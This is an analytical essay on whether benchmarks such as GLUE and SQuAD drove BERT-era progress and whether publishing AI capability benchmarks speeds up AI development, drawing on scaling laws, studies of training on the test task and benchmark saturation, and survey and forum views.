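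To explain the disagreement, Liu and colleagues suggest that Devlin's team may have dropped the exercise but kept its paired inputs. Half the inputs would then still have joined two unrelated passages, which shortened the stretches of continuous text the network could learn from. The length of these stretches does seem to matter. When Liu's team kept the exercise but used pairs of single sentences instead of longer passages, the SQuAD 2.0 score fell from 78.7 to 76.2.

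Quanta Magazine overstated the result in 2019 when it reported that the exercise "actually degraded performance". Most of the differences in RoBERTa's comparison are around a point or less, and the tests didn't include QNLI, where the exercise had seemed to help most. RoBERTa later beat BERT-large on QNLI without the exercise, so a strong model, at least, doesn't need it.

The exercise shows that target tasks influenced the design of a general method, and that such influence can be useless. BERT's designers added the exercise to suit two popular kinds of test, and another team got slightly better scores on most of the tests it ran by removing it. GLUE accounts for little of this influence. Seven of its nine tasks involve comparing two texts, but so do SQuAD and the older inference datasets. Devlin and colleagues also describe the exercise as closely related to earlier training methods, including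 the one in Bowman's 2017 paper.

Their more important choice, using context on both sides of a word, also came partly from a target task. They argue that reading only from left to right could be "very harmful" for tasks such as question answering. SQuAD was the main test of this kind, and using both sides helped most there. Lee gave Quanta Magazine a more general reason, calling the left-to-right approach "an unnecessarily restrictive constraint". Both reasons could be true, and ELMo had already combined a forward and a backward model. Still, SQuAD is more likely than GLUE to have influenced BERT's central idea.

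### Training text chosen to resemble a test

RoBERTa was pretrained on about 160 GB of text from five collections. One of them, STORIES, makes up 31 GB, or about a fifth. Trieu Trinh and Quoc Le (a co-author of the 2015 paper) had created it by filtering web pages to match the story-like style of Winograd schemas, the pronoun problems behind WNLI and WSC.

This blurs the line between general methods and benchmark-specific work. The text in STORIES was chosen because it resembles a particular test, but pretraining on it looks like a general method because it uses no labels and happens once for all tasks. A model pretrained on STORIES might do better on pronoun problems than its general ability would suggest, and comparing fine-tuning techniques would not reveal why.

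How much STORIES helped is unknown, because Liu and colleagues added it together with the news and web collections. They also note that their experiments don't separate the amount of text from its variety. With the same number of training steps, all the extra text raised scores on MNLI and SQuAD 2.0 by less than half a point. They did not report scores for that comparison on WNLI, where an effect would be most likely.

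Other models suggest that the corpus wasn't essential. Neither XLNet nor T5 used it. XLNet did about as well as RoBERTa on WNLI, and T5 did better than RoBERTa on SuperGLUE's version of the task, though T5 was also about 30 times larger. The corpus therefore shows that a test can influence the choice of pretraining text, but not that this influence raised the score. The Winograd Schema Challenge also dates from 2011, years before GLUE borrowed from it.

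### What the people involved remember

Researchers' accounts mostly agree with the dates. A 2019 Quanta Magazine article dates Bowman's idea for GLUE to autumn 2017, around the time ELMo took the lead on SQuAD. According to the article, groups at OpenAI, the University of San Francisco, the Allen Institute for AI and the University of Washington arrived at language-model pretraining simultaneously in early 2018. In his slides, Bowman calls ELMo "concurrent work" and the first major success of this kind of pretraining.

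When several groups reach the same idea at once, it usually means the ingredients were already available and no single group or test was necessary. The groups also used different tests, so it is hard to name one leaderboard that could have led them all to pretraining. Howard and Ruder classified whole documents, while Peters and colleagues worked on question answering, inference and sentence structure.

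BERT surprised GLUE's makers. Bowman recalled general "incredulity" because BERT's scores on many tasks were close to what people had thought was the limit. If GLUE's makers had designed it to bring about such a model, they might have expected the model to take longer, but the kind of model probably would not have surprised them as much.

After October 2018, however, there is good evidence that GLUE attracted effort. Bowman described Microsoft and Alibaba repeatedly overtaking each other at the top of the leaderboard "week by week" in spring 2019. By October 2019, systems built on BERT held nearly every position. Some people also moved between building benchmarks and building models, such as Omer Levy, who helped create GLUE and then worked on RoBERTa. But this effort went into improving pretrained models, and no one can say how much of it would have happened without GLUE.

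An oral history by Quanta Magazine (2025) suggests that BERT did much to direct research and created demand for new benchmarks, rather than a benchmark creating demand for a new model. Anna Rogers, then a young postdoc, remembers a research group deciding it had to work on BERT because that was the trend. Julian Michael, one of GLUE's makers, recalls that many projects were "dropped on the floor" when BERT came out. Scores then rose faster than expected, and people asked for more and harder benchmarks.

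Bowman's recollections suggest that a benchmark can also influence research without rewarding anyone, by making it easy to see which approach is working. Bowman often checked GLUE submissions, saw nearly every result arrive, and noticed that more and more of them were "old or simple ideas scaled up". Many researchers assumed at the time that transformers would not get much better than BERT without a new breakthrough. The leaderboard was evidence against this, and it helped convince Bowman that size was the main factor in how far the method would go. But this is one person's memory from several years later, and Bowman had an unusually good view of the leaderboard.

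### Models that tracked prediction error

OpenAI's later models depended even less on GLUE. Radford, Wu and colleagues (2019) introduced GPT-2, a model with 1.5 billion parameters, in *Language Models are Unsupervised Multitask Learners* and tested it without any fine-tuning. They mainly compared prediction error on eight collections of text, and GPT-2 set records on seven. They also tried it on reading comprehension, translation and summarisation, but did not design it to win on GLUE, where rivals fine-tuned on thousands of labelled examples.

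Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020) then studied how prediction error depends on size, in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*. They measured the loss, a number that is lower when a model gives higher probability to the words that actually come next. As long as the model had enough text and training, the loss followed a simple formula:

*L*(*N*) = (*N*_c / *N*)^0.076

Here *N* is the number of parameters, excluding word and position embeddings, and *N*_c is a constant. Increasing *N* tenfold multiplies the loss by 10^−0.076, or about 0.84, a 16% reduction. A lab could use this to predict a larger model's loss before paying to train it. GLUE scores didn't allow similar predictions, because they can't go above 100 and also depend on fine-tuning and small test sets.

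GPT-3 followed in May 2020, about 100 times larger than GPT-2. OpenAI reported its SuperGLUE scores, so it cared about public benchmarks as a way to show what the model could do. But it used the benchmark in its own way, by putting a few examples in the prompt. In the 2019 talk, Bowman had listed few-shot tests as one option for future benchmarks but doubted whether they would reflect the setting researchers were interested in, and he kept that doubt in the 2020 version. OpenAI adopted the few-shot setting before anyone had built a major benchmark around it.

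Bowman said in Quanta Magazine's oral history that the people in industry who did much of the early work on scaling had never been closely involved in academic language research, and that academics saw them as outsiders. This weakens the case that GLUE steered their work, since its makers belonged to the academic side. The scaling work could still have been influenced by other benchmarks. A fixed collection of text with a scoring rule is also a benchmark, and GPT-2's makers used eight public ones. However, a lab can measure prediction error on any text it has kept out of training, without anyone having to publish questions, labels or a leaderboard.

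### How research communities gather around benchmarks

Two 2021 studies looked at these patterns across machine learning, using data from Papers With Code, a website that linked papers to their datasets and results.

In *Research community dynamics behind popular AI benchmarks* (2021), Martínez-Plumed, Barredo and colleagues linked about 2,000 results on 25 benchmarks to their papers and grouped the researchers and institutions behind them into communities. Communities that mixed companies with universities, spanned several institutions and kept submitting results were more likely to set new records. This fits GLUE and SQuAD, since Microsoft, Alibaba and Google submitted repeatedly and Facebook built RoBERTa with the University of Washington. The study doesn't show whether persistence produces records or whether strong groups have more reason to continue.

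Koch, Denton and colleagues (2021), in *Reduced, Reused and Recycled*, studied which datasets researchers used between 2015 and 2020. They measured concentration with the Gini coefficient, which is 0 if papers on a task use all its datasets equally and approaches 1 if nearly all papers use the same one. Within task communities, researchers concentrated on fewer datasets over time. They also often borrowed datasets from other tasks, and a few elite institutions had created most of the heavily used datasets. A small number of dataset makers could therefore influence what many researchers measured.

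Neither study shows that benchmarks change which methods people invent. Researchers might converge on a dataset because it suits the methods they already have, as many did with GLUE after BERT. Both studies also cover many fields, including computer vision, so they give only indirect evidence about language research in 2018. To detect steering, researchers would need to measure how groups' work changed after a benchmark appeared and compare that with similar groups that had no new benchmark. Even this design would be hard to apply to pretraining, which spread through the whole field within about a year and left almost no groups for comparison.

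## What the episode can and cannot show about publishing benchmarks today

The lack of a comparison group also limits what BERT and GLUE can add to the current debate over publishing benchmarks. Most people in that debate accept that new benchmarks could speed up AI at least a little. They disagree about how much, and about whether better knowledge of what AI can do is worth the speedup. None of the contributions described here cites BERT or GLUE. The episode still seems relevant because one general method raised scores on many benchmarks at once, but without a comparison group, this doesn't show that the benchmarks hardly mattered.

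### Who holds which view

In November 2023 the grant-maker Open Philanthropy invited proposals for benchmarks of AI agents, systems that carry out tasks over many steps. Ajeya Cotra, who ran the call, acknowledged that such work could speed up AI development. Good results might reveal commercial uses and attract investment, and better tests might help researchers improve their designs faster. Cotra considered such a speedup harmful but expected the benefits to outweigh it.

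Before the launch, Cotra asked 47 people who had worked full-time on AI risk for years whether the project would do more good than harm. Thirty answered. Of these, 25 were positive or leaned that way, one leaned negative and four had no idea. Many were less sure than these totals suggest, since 11 of the 30 said their first instinct was that they felt torn. Some let Cotra publish their names:

- Daniel Kokotajlo and Jonathan Uesato were positive.
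- Adam Gleave, Buck Shlegeris, Evan Hubinger and Michael Aird leaned positive.
- Oliver Habryka leaned positive too, but thought it would be bad if a grant paid for something like a $5 million run to train a frontier model on games.
- Nate Soares had no idea. Soares saw a good chance that evaluations would give a false sense of security, and knew of no workable plan for reacting if they did find dangerous abilities.

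One reader objected that Cotra had a lot of influence over funding in the field, had chosen the respondents and could see who gave which answer. The survey is therefore good evidence that this group would not have blocked the project, but weaker evidence that the project was safe.

British and American government institutes have since used some of the resulting benchmarks to test Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1 before release. In a second call, in 2025, Open Philanthropy preferred tests of specific dangerous abilities, such as cyberattacks, to tests of general skills such as coding. But its list also included AI research, the ability most likely to speed up progress in all the others.

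Paul Christiano (2023), in *Thoughts on sharing information about language model capabilities*, made a detailed case for openness. Christiano then led the Alignment Research Center, whose evaluations team tested models for dangerous abilities. Christiano's "wild guess" was that the benefits of sharing such information, including test tasks and results, are 5 to 10 times the cost of acceleration. Several reasons for expecting a small cost apply to benchmarks:

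- The people pushing AI forward already know their models well, so published results mostly inform outsiders.
- Those people are already short of other things, such as computing power and trained staff, so extra enthusiasm adds little.
- Recent progress came mainly from larger scale and better efficiency, and did not depend much on a detailed picture of what models could do.
- Investment that comes earlier uses up easy improvements, which slows progress later.

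The last reason rests on Christiano's guess that speeding up AI by one day now might slow it by half a day later, and that a day is worth about twice as much once AI is very powerful. The net effect would be −1 + 0.5 × 2 = 0. If the later slowdown is only a fifth of a day, the net effect is −1 + 0.2 × 2 = −0.6, so most of the loss remains. Christiano accepts a range from 0 to 0.9 days for the later slowdown, and notes that the average over all kinds of progress must be 0. The argument therefore works only if benchmarks mainly speed up work that has had little investment so far.

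The BERT episode seems to support the point about scale. Christiano also observes that people independently discovered chain-of-thought prompting, in which a model writes out its reasoning, several times within two months of GPT-3's release. Similarly, several groups arrived at pretraining at about the same time.

Opinions were less favourable in the forum thread *Is benchmarking AI capabilities positive EV?*. Charlie Guthmann started it in February 2026 by listing better forecasting and infrastructure for treaties as points in favour of benchmarking, and faster AI development as a point against. Michael Dickens named two ways benchmarks could speed up AI: they make progress more visible, which attracts investment, and they help companies learn how to build stronger systems. Nick Laing added competition for the top of the leaderboard, and thought benchmarking was probably harmful on balance,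 though Laing expected it to speed up AI only slightly. Dickens and Laing both doubted that a benchmark result would ever lead anyone in power to act.

In another forum thread, someone asked why people count capability benchmarks as safety work. One contributor answered that capabilities are "not bottlenecked on benchmarks", so adding more would make almost no difference to progress. Another suggested that AI companies have plenty of internal tests, and that public ones mostly help everyone else keep up. The original poster was unconvinced, because a test of AI research skills seemed useful to anyone trying to build an AI researcher. Someone else pointed out that a benchmark designed to convince skeptics can also convince skeptical investors.

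These people are partly talking about different things. Dickens and Laing worry about investment and competition as well as research, while the "bottleneck" reply is only about whether developers know where to improve. That reply is also about adding one more benchmark to a field that already has many, not about the combined effect of all benchmarks.

### Two worlds with the same scores

A simple model shows how far simultaneous gains can settle any of this. Suppose that models improve on several benchmarks over a year, and split each gain into two parts:

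gain on benchmark *i* = common part + part specific to *i*

The common part comes from general methods such as pretraining, and the specific part from work on that one benchmark. Here is an example with three benchmarks:

| | Benchmark A | Benchmark B | Benchmark C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common part | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Specific part | 1 | 2 | 6 |
| Gain | 11 | 12 | 16 |

Someone who sees only the bottom row can't be sure of the rows above it. A common part of 4 and benchmark-specific parts of 7, 8 and 12 would give the same gains. Simultaneous gains are evidence of a large common part only if teams are unlikely to have done a lot of separate work on every benchmark at once.

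BERT's gains probably did not come from tailoring the model to particular tasks, since Devlin and colleagues used one pretrained network for eleven tasks and added very little for each. A new test can also help separate general improvement from work aimed at one benchmark. If models gain 10 points on a test that no team has worked on, general improvement probably accounts for nearly all of the gain. The later GLUE gains were more mixed, with better pretraining accounting for about half of RoBERTa's lead over BERT.

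The next step is where the tempting conclusion fails. The common part can itself be split, into progress that would have happened without benchmarks and progress that happened because benchmarks influenced the work on general methods. They might have done so by showing researchers which method worked, or by attracting money. Compare two imaginary worlds:

| | World 1 | World 2 |
|---|---|---|
| General progress that would have happened anyway | 10 | 6 |
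| General progress due to benchmarks | 0 | 4 |
| Common part | 10 | 10 |
| Gains on A, B and C | 11, 12, 16 | 11, 12, 16 |

In World 1, benchmarks had no effect on general methods. In World 2, general methods would have added only 6 points a year without benchmarks, so the same 10 points would have taken 20 months instead of 12. The scores are identical in both worlds, even though benchmarks brought progress forward by eight months in World 2.

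More benchmarks would not help us distinguish the two worlds, because comparing the gains on C and A cancels out the common part and leaves 16 − 11 = 5 in both. A new test would not help, because models in World 2 would also gain 10 points on it, using methods that researchers had developed with the help of the old tests. Withholding one benchmark for a year would show what teams do specifically for that benchmark, but would hardly change the common part. To measure the common part, we would need a similar research field without benchmarks, which doesn't exist.

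Benchmarks could even have slowed general progress. A team that spends a month on a special format for a small pronoun task has less time to improve pretraining. Then the 4 in World 2 would be negative, and the scores would again look the same.

Developers in World 2 might also already have enough benchmarks. Suppose that 40 benchmarks together produced its 4 extra points, or 0.1 each on average. One more might add less than 0.1 if the existing ones already show which methods work, or more if it tests something that nobody could measure before. So someone can believe that benchmarks have sped up AI by months and still think that publishing another will do almost nothing.

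### Developers now train for the kind of task in the test

In the model, general training is separate from work on a benchmark. That was a fair description of BERT, but the two are harder to separate today.

In *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence* (2025), Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt studied "training on the test task", their term for using knowledge of a test's tasks during training without using its actual questions. For example, the developers of Qwen and Olmo 1.7 included instruction-and-answer data in pretraining, and those of Gemma and Llama 3 used benchmark scores to help choose their mix of pretraining text. The researchers consider this legitimate, or at least unavoidable, but it makes models hard to compare.

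They took 56 models with 70 million to 70 billion parameters and tested them on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge, and GSM8K, a set of maths problems that take several steps. They then fitted this formula to the accuracy *A*:

*A* = α · max(0, log *C* − *c*_e) + θ*N* + *r*

Here *C* is the computation used in pretraining, *c*_e is the point where models start to beat guessing, and *r* is the score from guessing. *N* is 1 for models trained after November 2023 and 0 for older ones, so θ is the newer models' average lead over older models with the same computation.

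Next, they fine-tuned all the models on the same data, about 100,000 examples for multiple-choice tasks and 600,000 for maths, and measured the lead again. Separately, they fine-tuned only the older models this way to see whether it would reproduce the lead.

| Difference in accuracy, in points | MMLU | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|
| Newer models' lead over older ones | 7.3 | 19.1 |
| The same lead after equal fine-tuning | 0.5 | 0.5 |
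| Older models' gain from training on the task | 8.6 | 22.3 |

At equal computation, most of the newer models' lead seems to have come from training on the test task. This result leaves out gains from using more computation, which were also large. The models date from 2024 or earlier and are far weaker than today's best.

In a further experiment, Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues tested models on HellaSwag and ARC, a set of school science questions. In the usual format for these tests, the model never sees the options as a list, and its answer is the option to which it gives the highest probability. Newer models had no clear lead in that format. When the researchers rewrote the questions as multiple choice, with all four options listed, the newer models led by about as much as they did on MMLU. They had probably become better at multiple-choice questions in general, rather than having memorised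 those in MMLU.

Skill at multiple choice complicates the simple model because it is neither specific to one benchmark nor a general ability. If many benchmarks use that format, a model that gets better at it will score higher on all of them, which will look like a gain in general ability.

On GLUE, every team had the same labelled training examples for each task, which is close to the correction that Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues recommend. Some teams added extra steps and data, but GLUE scores were still a better guide to differences in pretraining than raw benchmark scores are now.

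### Choosing pretraining text to match benchmarks

RoBERTa's pretraining text included one collection that resembled a particular test. Mizrahi and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks*, did the same thing on purpose with text from across the web, so they could measure the effect. Their method has four steps:

1. Use a BERT-like network to turn each benchmark example, and each of 10 million web documents, into a list of numbers, so that similar texts get similar lists.
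2. Have every benchmark example rank the documents by similarity. A document's score is the best rank it gets from any example.
3. Train a simple classifier to recognise documents in the top 10%.
4. Run the classifier on the whole collection and keep the best tenth of the text.

The researchers matched the text only to training examples wherever a benchmark had them. Matching it to the test questions instead made almost no difference (62.4 against 62.3 on average). They also trained more than 500 models of different sizes. When they matched the text to ten standard benchmarks, models needed 1.8 to 2.8 times less computation than with the best existing filters to reach the same average score on those benchmarks.

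*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* estimates that better software reduces the computation needed for a given capability about sixfold each year. At that rate, a factor of 1.8 equals about four months of software progress, and a factor of 2.8 about seven months. But the gain is one-off and applies only to the ten benchmarks that the researchers had targeted.

Results on other benchmarks matter more for the acceleration question. The table gives average scores for 7-billion-parameter models trained on 1.4 trillion tokens from one of the two web collections.

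| How the researchers chose the text | Ten standard benchmarks | 39 other benchmarks |
|---|---|---|
| Best existing filter | 64.8 | 46.3 |
| Matched to the ten | 66.5 | 44.2 |
| Matched to the 39 | 65.0 | 46.4 |

Matching the training text to the ten benchmarks raised their average by 1.7 points but lowered the average on the other 39 by 2.1. The trade-off was much worse when the target was narrower. A model whose training text matched only WinoGrande, a large set of pronoun problems, scored 27.7 on MMLU, barely above the 25 expected from guessing. A model whose training text matched MMLU scored 53.0.

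Matching text to the 39 varied benchmarks didn't have this drawback. On the ten standard benchmarks, which had played no part in choosing its text, the model did slightly better than one trained with the existing filter and 1.7 points better than one trained on unfiltered text. In smaller runs, scores on the ten didn't improve when the researchers went from one target benchmark to five, but rose steadily as they added more.

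This experiment changed only the use of benchmarks in training, so it provides evidence that the BERT episode lacks. It shows that a large and varied set of public benchmarks can improve general training. The advantage over the existing filter was small, but Mizrahi and colleagues point out that the filter's makers had also chosen it by testing candidates against benchmarks. The comparison therefore understates the total contribution of benchmarks, but it may be a fair guide to what more of them would add.

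### Benchmarks as patterns for training tasks

A published benchmark may also give developers a template for reinforcement learning. In this training, a model attempts a task, a program or another model scores the result, and successful behaviour becomes more likely. A benchmark that a computer can score already supplies the tasks and a way to check them. Tasks for agents can teach a model to carry out whole pieces of work, whereas training on GLUE's labelled examples taught it to choose labels.

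Developers certainly train models on the same broad kinds of tasks that appear in public tests. *Scaling Agentic Data for Long-Horizon Terminal Intelligence* (2026) describes 1,535 tasks for training agents that work in a computer's command line. The team compared all of them with 3,251 items from 12 groups of benchmarks, including three versions of Terminal-Bench, looking for identical passages, near-duplicates and tasks with the same meaning. A check like this can catch copied questions, but it isn't meant to stop developers from training a model on the same type of task.

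Most developers keep their training data secret, so it is much harder to say how much of the progress in today's leading models comes from tasks modelled on public benchmarks. One known case is SWE-benchVerified, which tests whether models can fix real problems in software projects. Akhtar and colleagues cite an OpenAI finding that scores on it increasingly reflect how much a model has trained on code from those projects, rather than its general coding ability. If that is typical, copying benchmarks raises scores more than it speeds up AI progress. But an agent that practises on thousands of varied tasks might gain more broadly, as the models trained on text matched to the 39 benchmarks did.

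### Scores still move together

If work on separate benchmarks were now the main source of progress, a model's score on one test would say little about its score on another. In fact it says a lot. For *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, Anson Ho and colleagues at the research group Epoch AI and at Google DeepMind collected 1,324 scores of 179 models on 38 benchmarks. They gave each model a single capability number, *C*, and each benchmark a difficulty, *D*, and a slope, α. The predicted score is

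σ(α(*C* − *D*))

where σ is an S-shaped curve that rises from 0 to 100%. A model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty scores 50%.

The curve explains why general progress can produce unequal gains. Suppose a model's capability rises from 2 to 3 and α is 1. On an easy benchmark with difficulty 0, its score rises from 88% to 95%, a gain of 7 points. On a harder one with difficulty 2.5, it rises from 38% to 62%, a gain of 24 points, even though nobody worked specifically on that benchmark. The uneven gains that BERT made on GLUE's tasks could partly have the same cause.

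One number per model predicts most scores quite well. The average *R*², the share of the variation in scores that the predictions account for, was 0.71 on benchmarks with more than 25 scores and 0.81 on those with more than 40. Claude models, however, did better than predicted on SWE-bench Verified, and several did worse than predicted on GeoBench, which uses images. Gemini models tended to show the opposite pattern. The researchers took this as weak evidence that Anthropic and Google had optimised for different things.

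These figures are good evidence of a large common part, but there are two reasons not to conclude more from them. If every developer prepared for every popular benchmark to a similar degree, that alone would make scores rise together. The models also differ enormously in ability, which makes *R*² high even when specific strengths are large. Suppose general ability spreads scores with a standard deviation of 20 points, and specific strengths with one of 10. General ability then explains 20² / (20² + 10²), or 80%, of the variation. Among the few best models, general ability might spread scores by only 5 points. With the same specific strengths, it would then explain only 5² / (5² + 10²), or 20%, of the variation.

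Recent top results fit this pattern. Epoch AI publishes a regularly updated version of the capability number, the Epoch Capabilities Index. In *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, Lee gives OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra an overall score of 166 and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 a score of 164. Astra set a record of 170 on the maths version of the index, but on software engineering it scored 164 and Fable scored 167. The overall gap is only two points, and updates to the index can be that large. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, gave Fable 5.1 a score of 166 in October, two points above the score Lee gives.

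Epoch AI also tests models on its own staff's work, such as designing graphics and planning research. Graders check the results against Epoch AI's standards for employees, and a score of 100% would mean that a model could take over the task. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra both averaged 65% in October 2026. It also gives several reasons why benchmarks can overstate how useful AI is at work, including that developers sometimes train models for the benchmark and that benchmarks mostly contain tasks that are easy to grade.

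The next versions of both models also fell short. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tested them and four other models on real tasks from Epoch AI. None met the employee standard, including the two models at the top of the index. A model can therefore lead on benchmarks without doing this harder-to-grade work well enough to take it over.

The common part covers everything benchmarks share, which includes their format as well as a dependence on general ability. Epoch AI's *RIP Classic Reasoning Benchmarks. What's Next?* (May 2026) describes the usual reasoning test as a set of text-only questions that human experts can solve in a few hours, with answers that are easy to grade. Many such tests in science, maths and coding had saturated by then, much as GLUE and SuperGLUE had. Yet top models scored only about 40% when they had to find the step in an IKEA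 manual that first used each part. If benchmarks do speed up AI, they may mostly speed up progress on abilities that suit this format.

### Which benchmarks saturate

Akhtar and colleagues' study of 60 benchmarks provides another way to check for the effects of benchmark-specific work. If this work were the main cause of saturation, popular benchmarks should saturate more than obscure ones of the same age, since more teams try to do well on them. The researchers found no clear sign of this after accounting for age. Neither the number of citations (a correlation of 0.22) nor how often developers' reports included a benchmark (0.05) had a statistically significant link with saturation. With only 60 benchmarks, though, they could easily have missed a moderate effect.

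Age and the size of the test set had the most consistent links to saturation. About 43% of benchmarks less than two years old had saturated, compared with 55% of those more than five years old, although this difference wasn't statistically significant by itself. Akhtar and colleagues think repeated optimisation against a fixed test explains the effect of age, but they say their data can't establish the cause. General progress in models is at least as good an explanation. People designed the older tests to be hard for weaker models, so better models would saturate them even if nobody had worked on them. The result for popularity fits general progress better than repeated optimisation.

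The link between test size and saturation is partly built into the index, which rates a larger test as less saturated even when the gap between the top models is the same.

Hiding the test questions made no measurable difference to saturation, and neither did asking for free-form answers instead of multiple choice. The first result is weak because only 4 of the 60 benchmarks had private test sets, but it is consistent with GLUE, which saturated within about fifteen months despite its hidden labels. This suggests that hiding test data may keep scores trustworthy without keeping a benchmark difficult for long. Benchmarks assembled by experts were less saturated than others of similar age.

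### Which claims about acceleration the episode weakens

The episode counts most against the idea that AI improves at a task only after someone publishes a benchmark for it. BERT raised scores on many tests, including SWAG, which was then about two months old, with little work specific to any of them. If an ability depends mainly on general methods, not publishing a test of it would probably not delay it for long.

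The episode also makes rising scores weaker evidence that a benchmark caused progress. SuperGLUE's scores rose very quickly after its release, but mostly because its tasks had been chosen to be hard for BERT and later networks were bigger and better pretrained. A fast rise on a new benchmark in 2026 could have the same explanation. To show that the benchmark sped up progress, someone would have to compare progress on the ability it tests with progress on similar abilities that nobody had tested.

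The episode does little to weaken the claim that benchmarks influence general methods. GLUE probably didn't lead to pretraining, given the timing, but older tests such as SQuAD may have contributed, and at least one of GLUE's creators came to believe, partly because of its leaderboard, that size was what mattered. We can't determine the extent of this influence from equal gains across tasks.

The episode also doesn't show how publishing benchmarks affects investment, the mechanism that Cotra, Christiano, Dickens and Laing all mention. BERT's and RoBERTa's scores don't show who decided to spend more on language models after seeing them. In 2018 Microsoft and Alibaba were eager to announce that they had beaten people on SQuAD, so companies clearly saw some commercial value in the result. Investors may also respond to a headline score whether it came from pretraining or from a trick that works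 on one task.

We also can't learn much from the episode about benchmarks as training material. Most of the scores on GLUE and SuperGLUE depended on labelled examples, so publishing those examples clearly helped with the measured tasks. But people now use benchmarks to choose pretraining text and can use them as templates for agents' training tasks, and neither use was common in 2018. The experiments of Mizrahi and colleagues are a better guide to those uses than anything from BERT's time. They suggest that a publisher worried about acceleration should be most careful about releasing large, varied sets of training tasks with automatic scoring. Publishing only the scores would give developers less to train on, though it could attract just as much investment.

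The episode also gives little support to the reassuring claim that developers already have all the benchmarks they need. GLUE appeared when researchers had few good ways to compare general language systems, so a useful test may have mattered more then than it would now. But Epoch AI's account of which tests still challenge models suggests that good measures of long, open-ended work are scarce today. A benchmark for such work could be more useful to developers than another set of exam questions, and it would also tell outsiders more about what AI can do.
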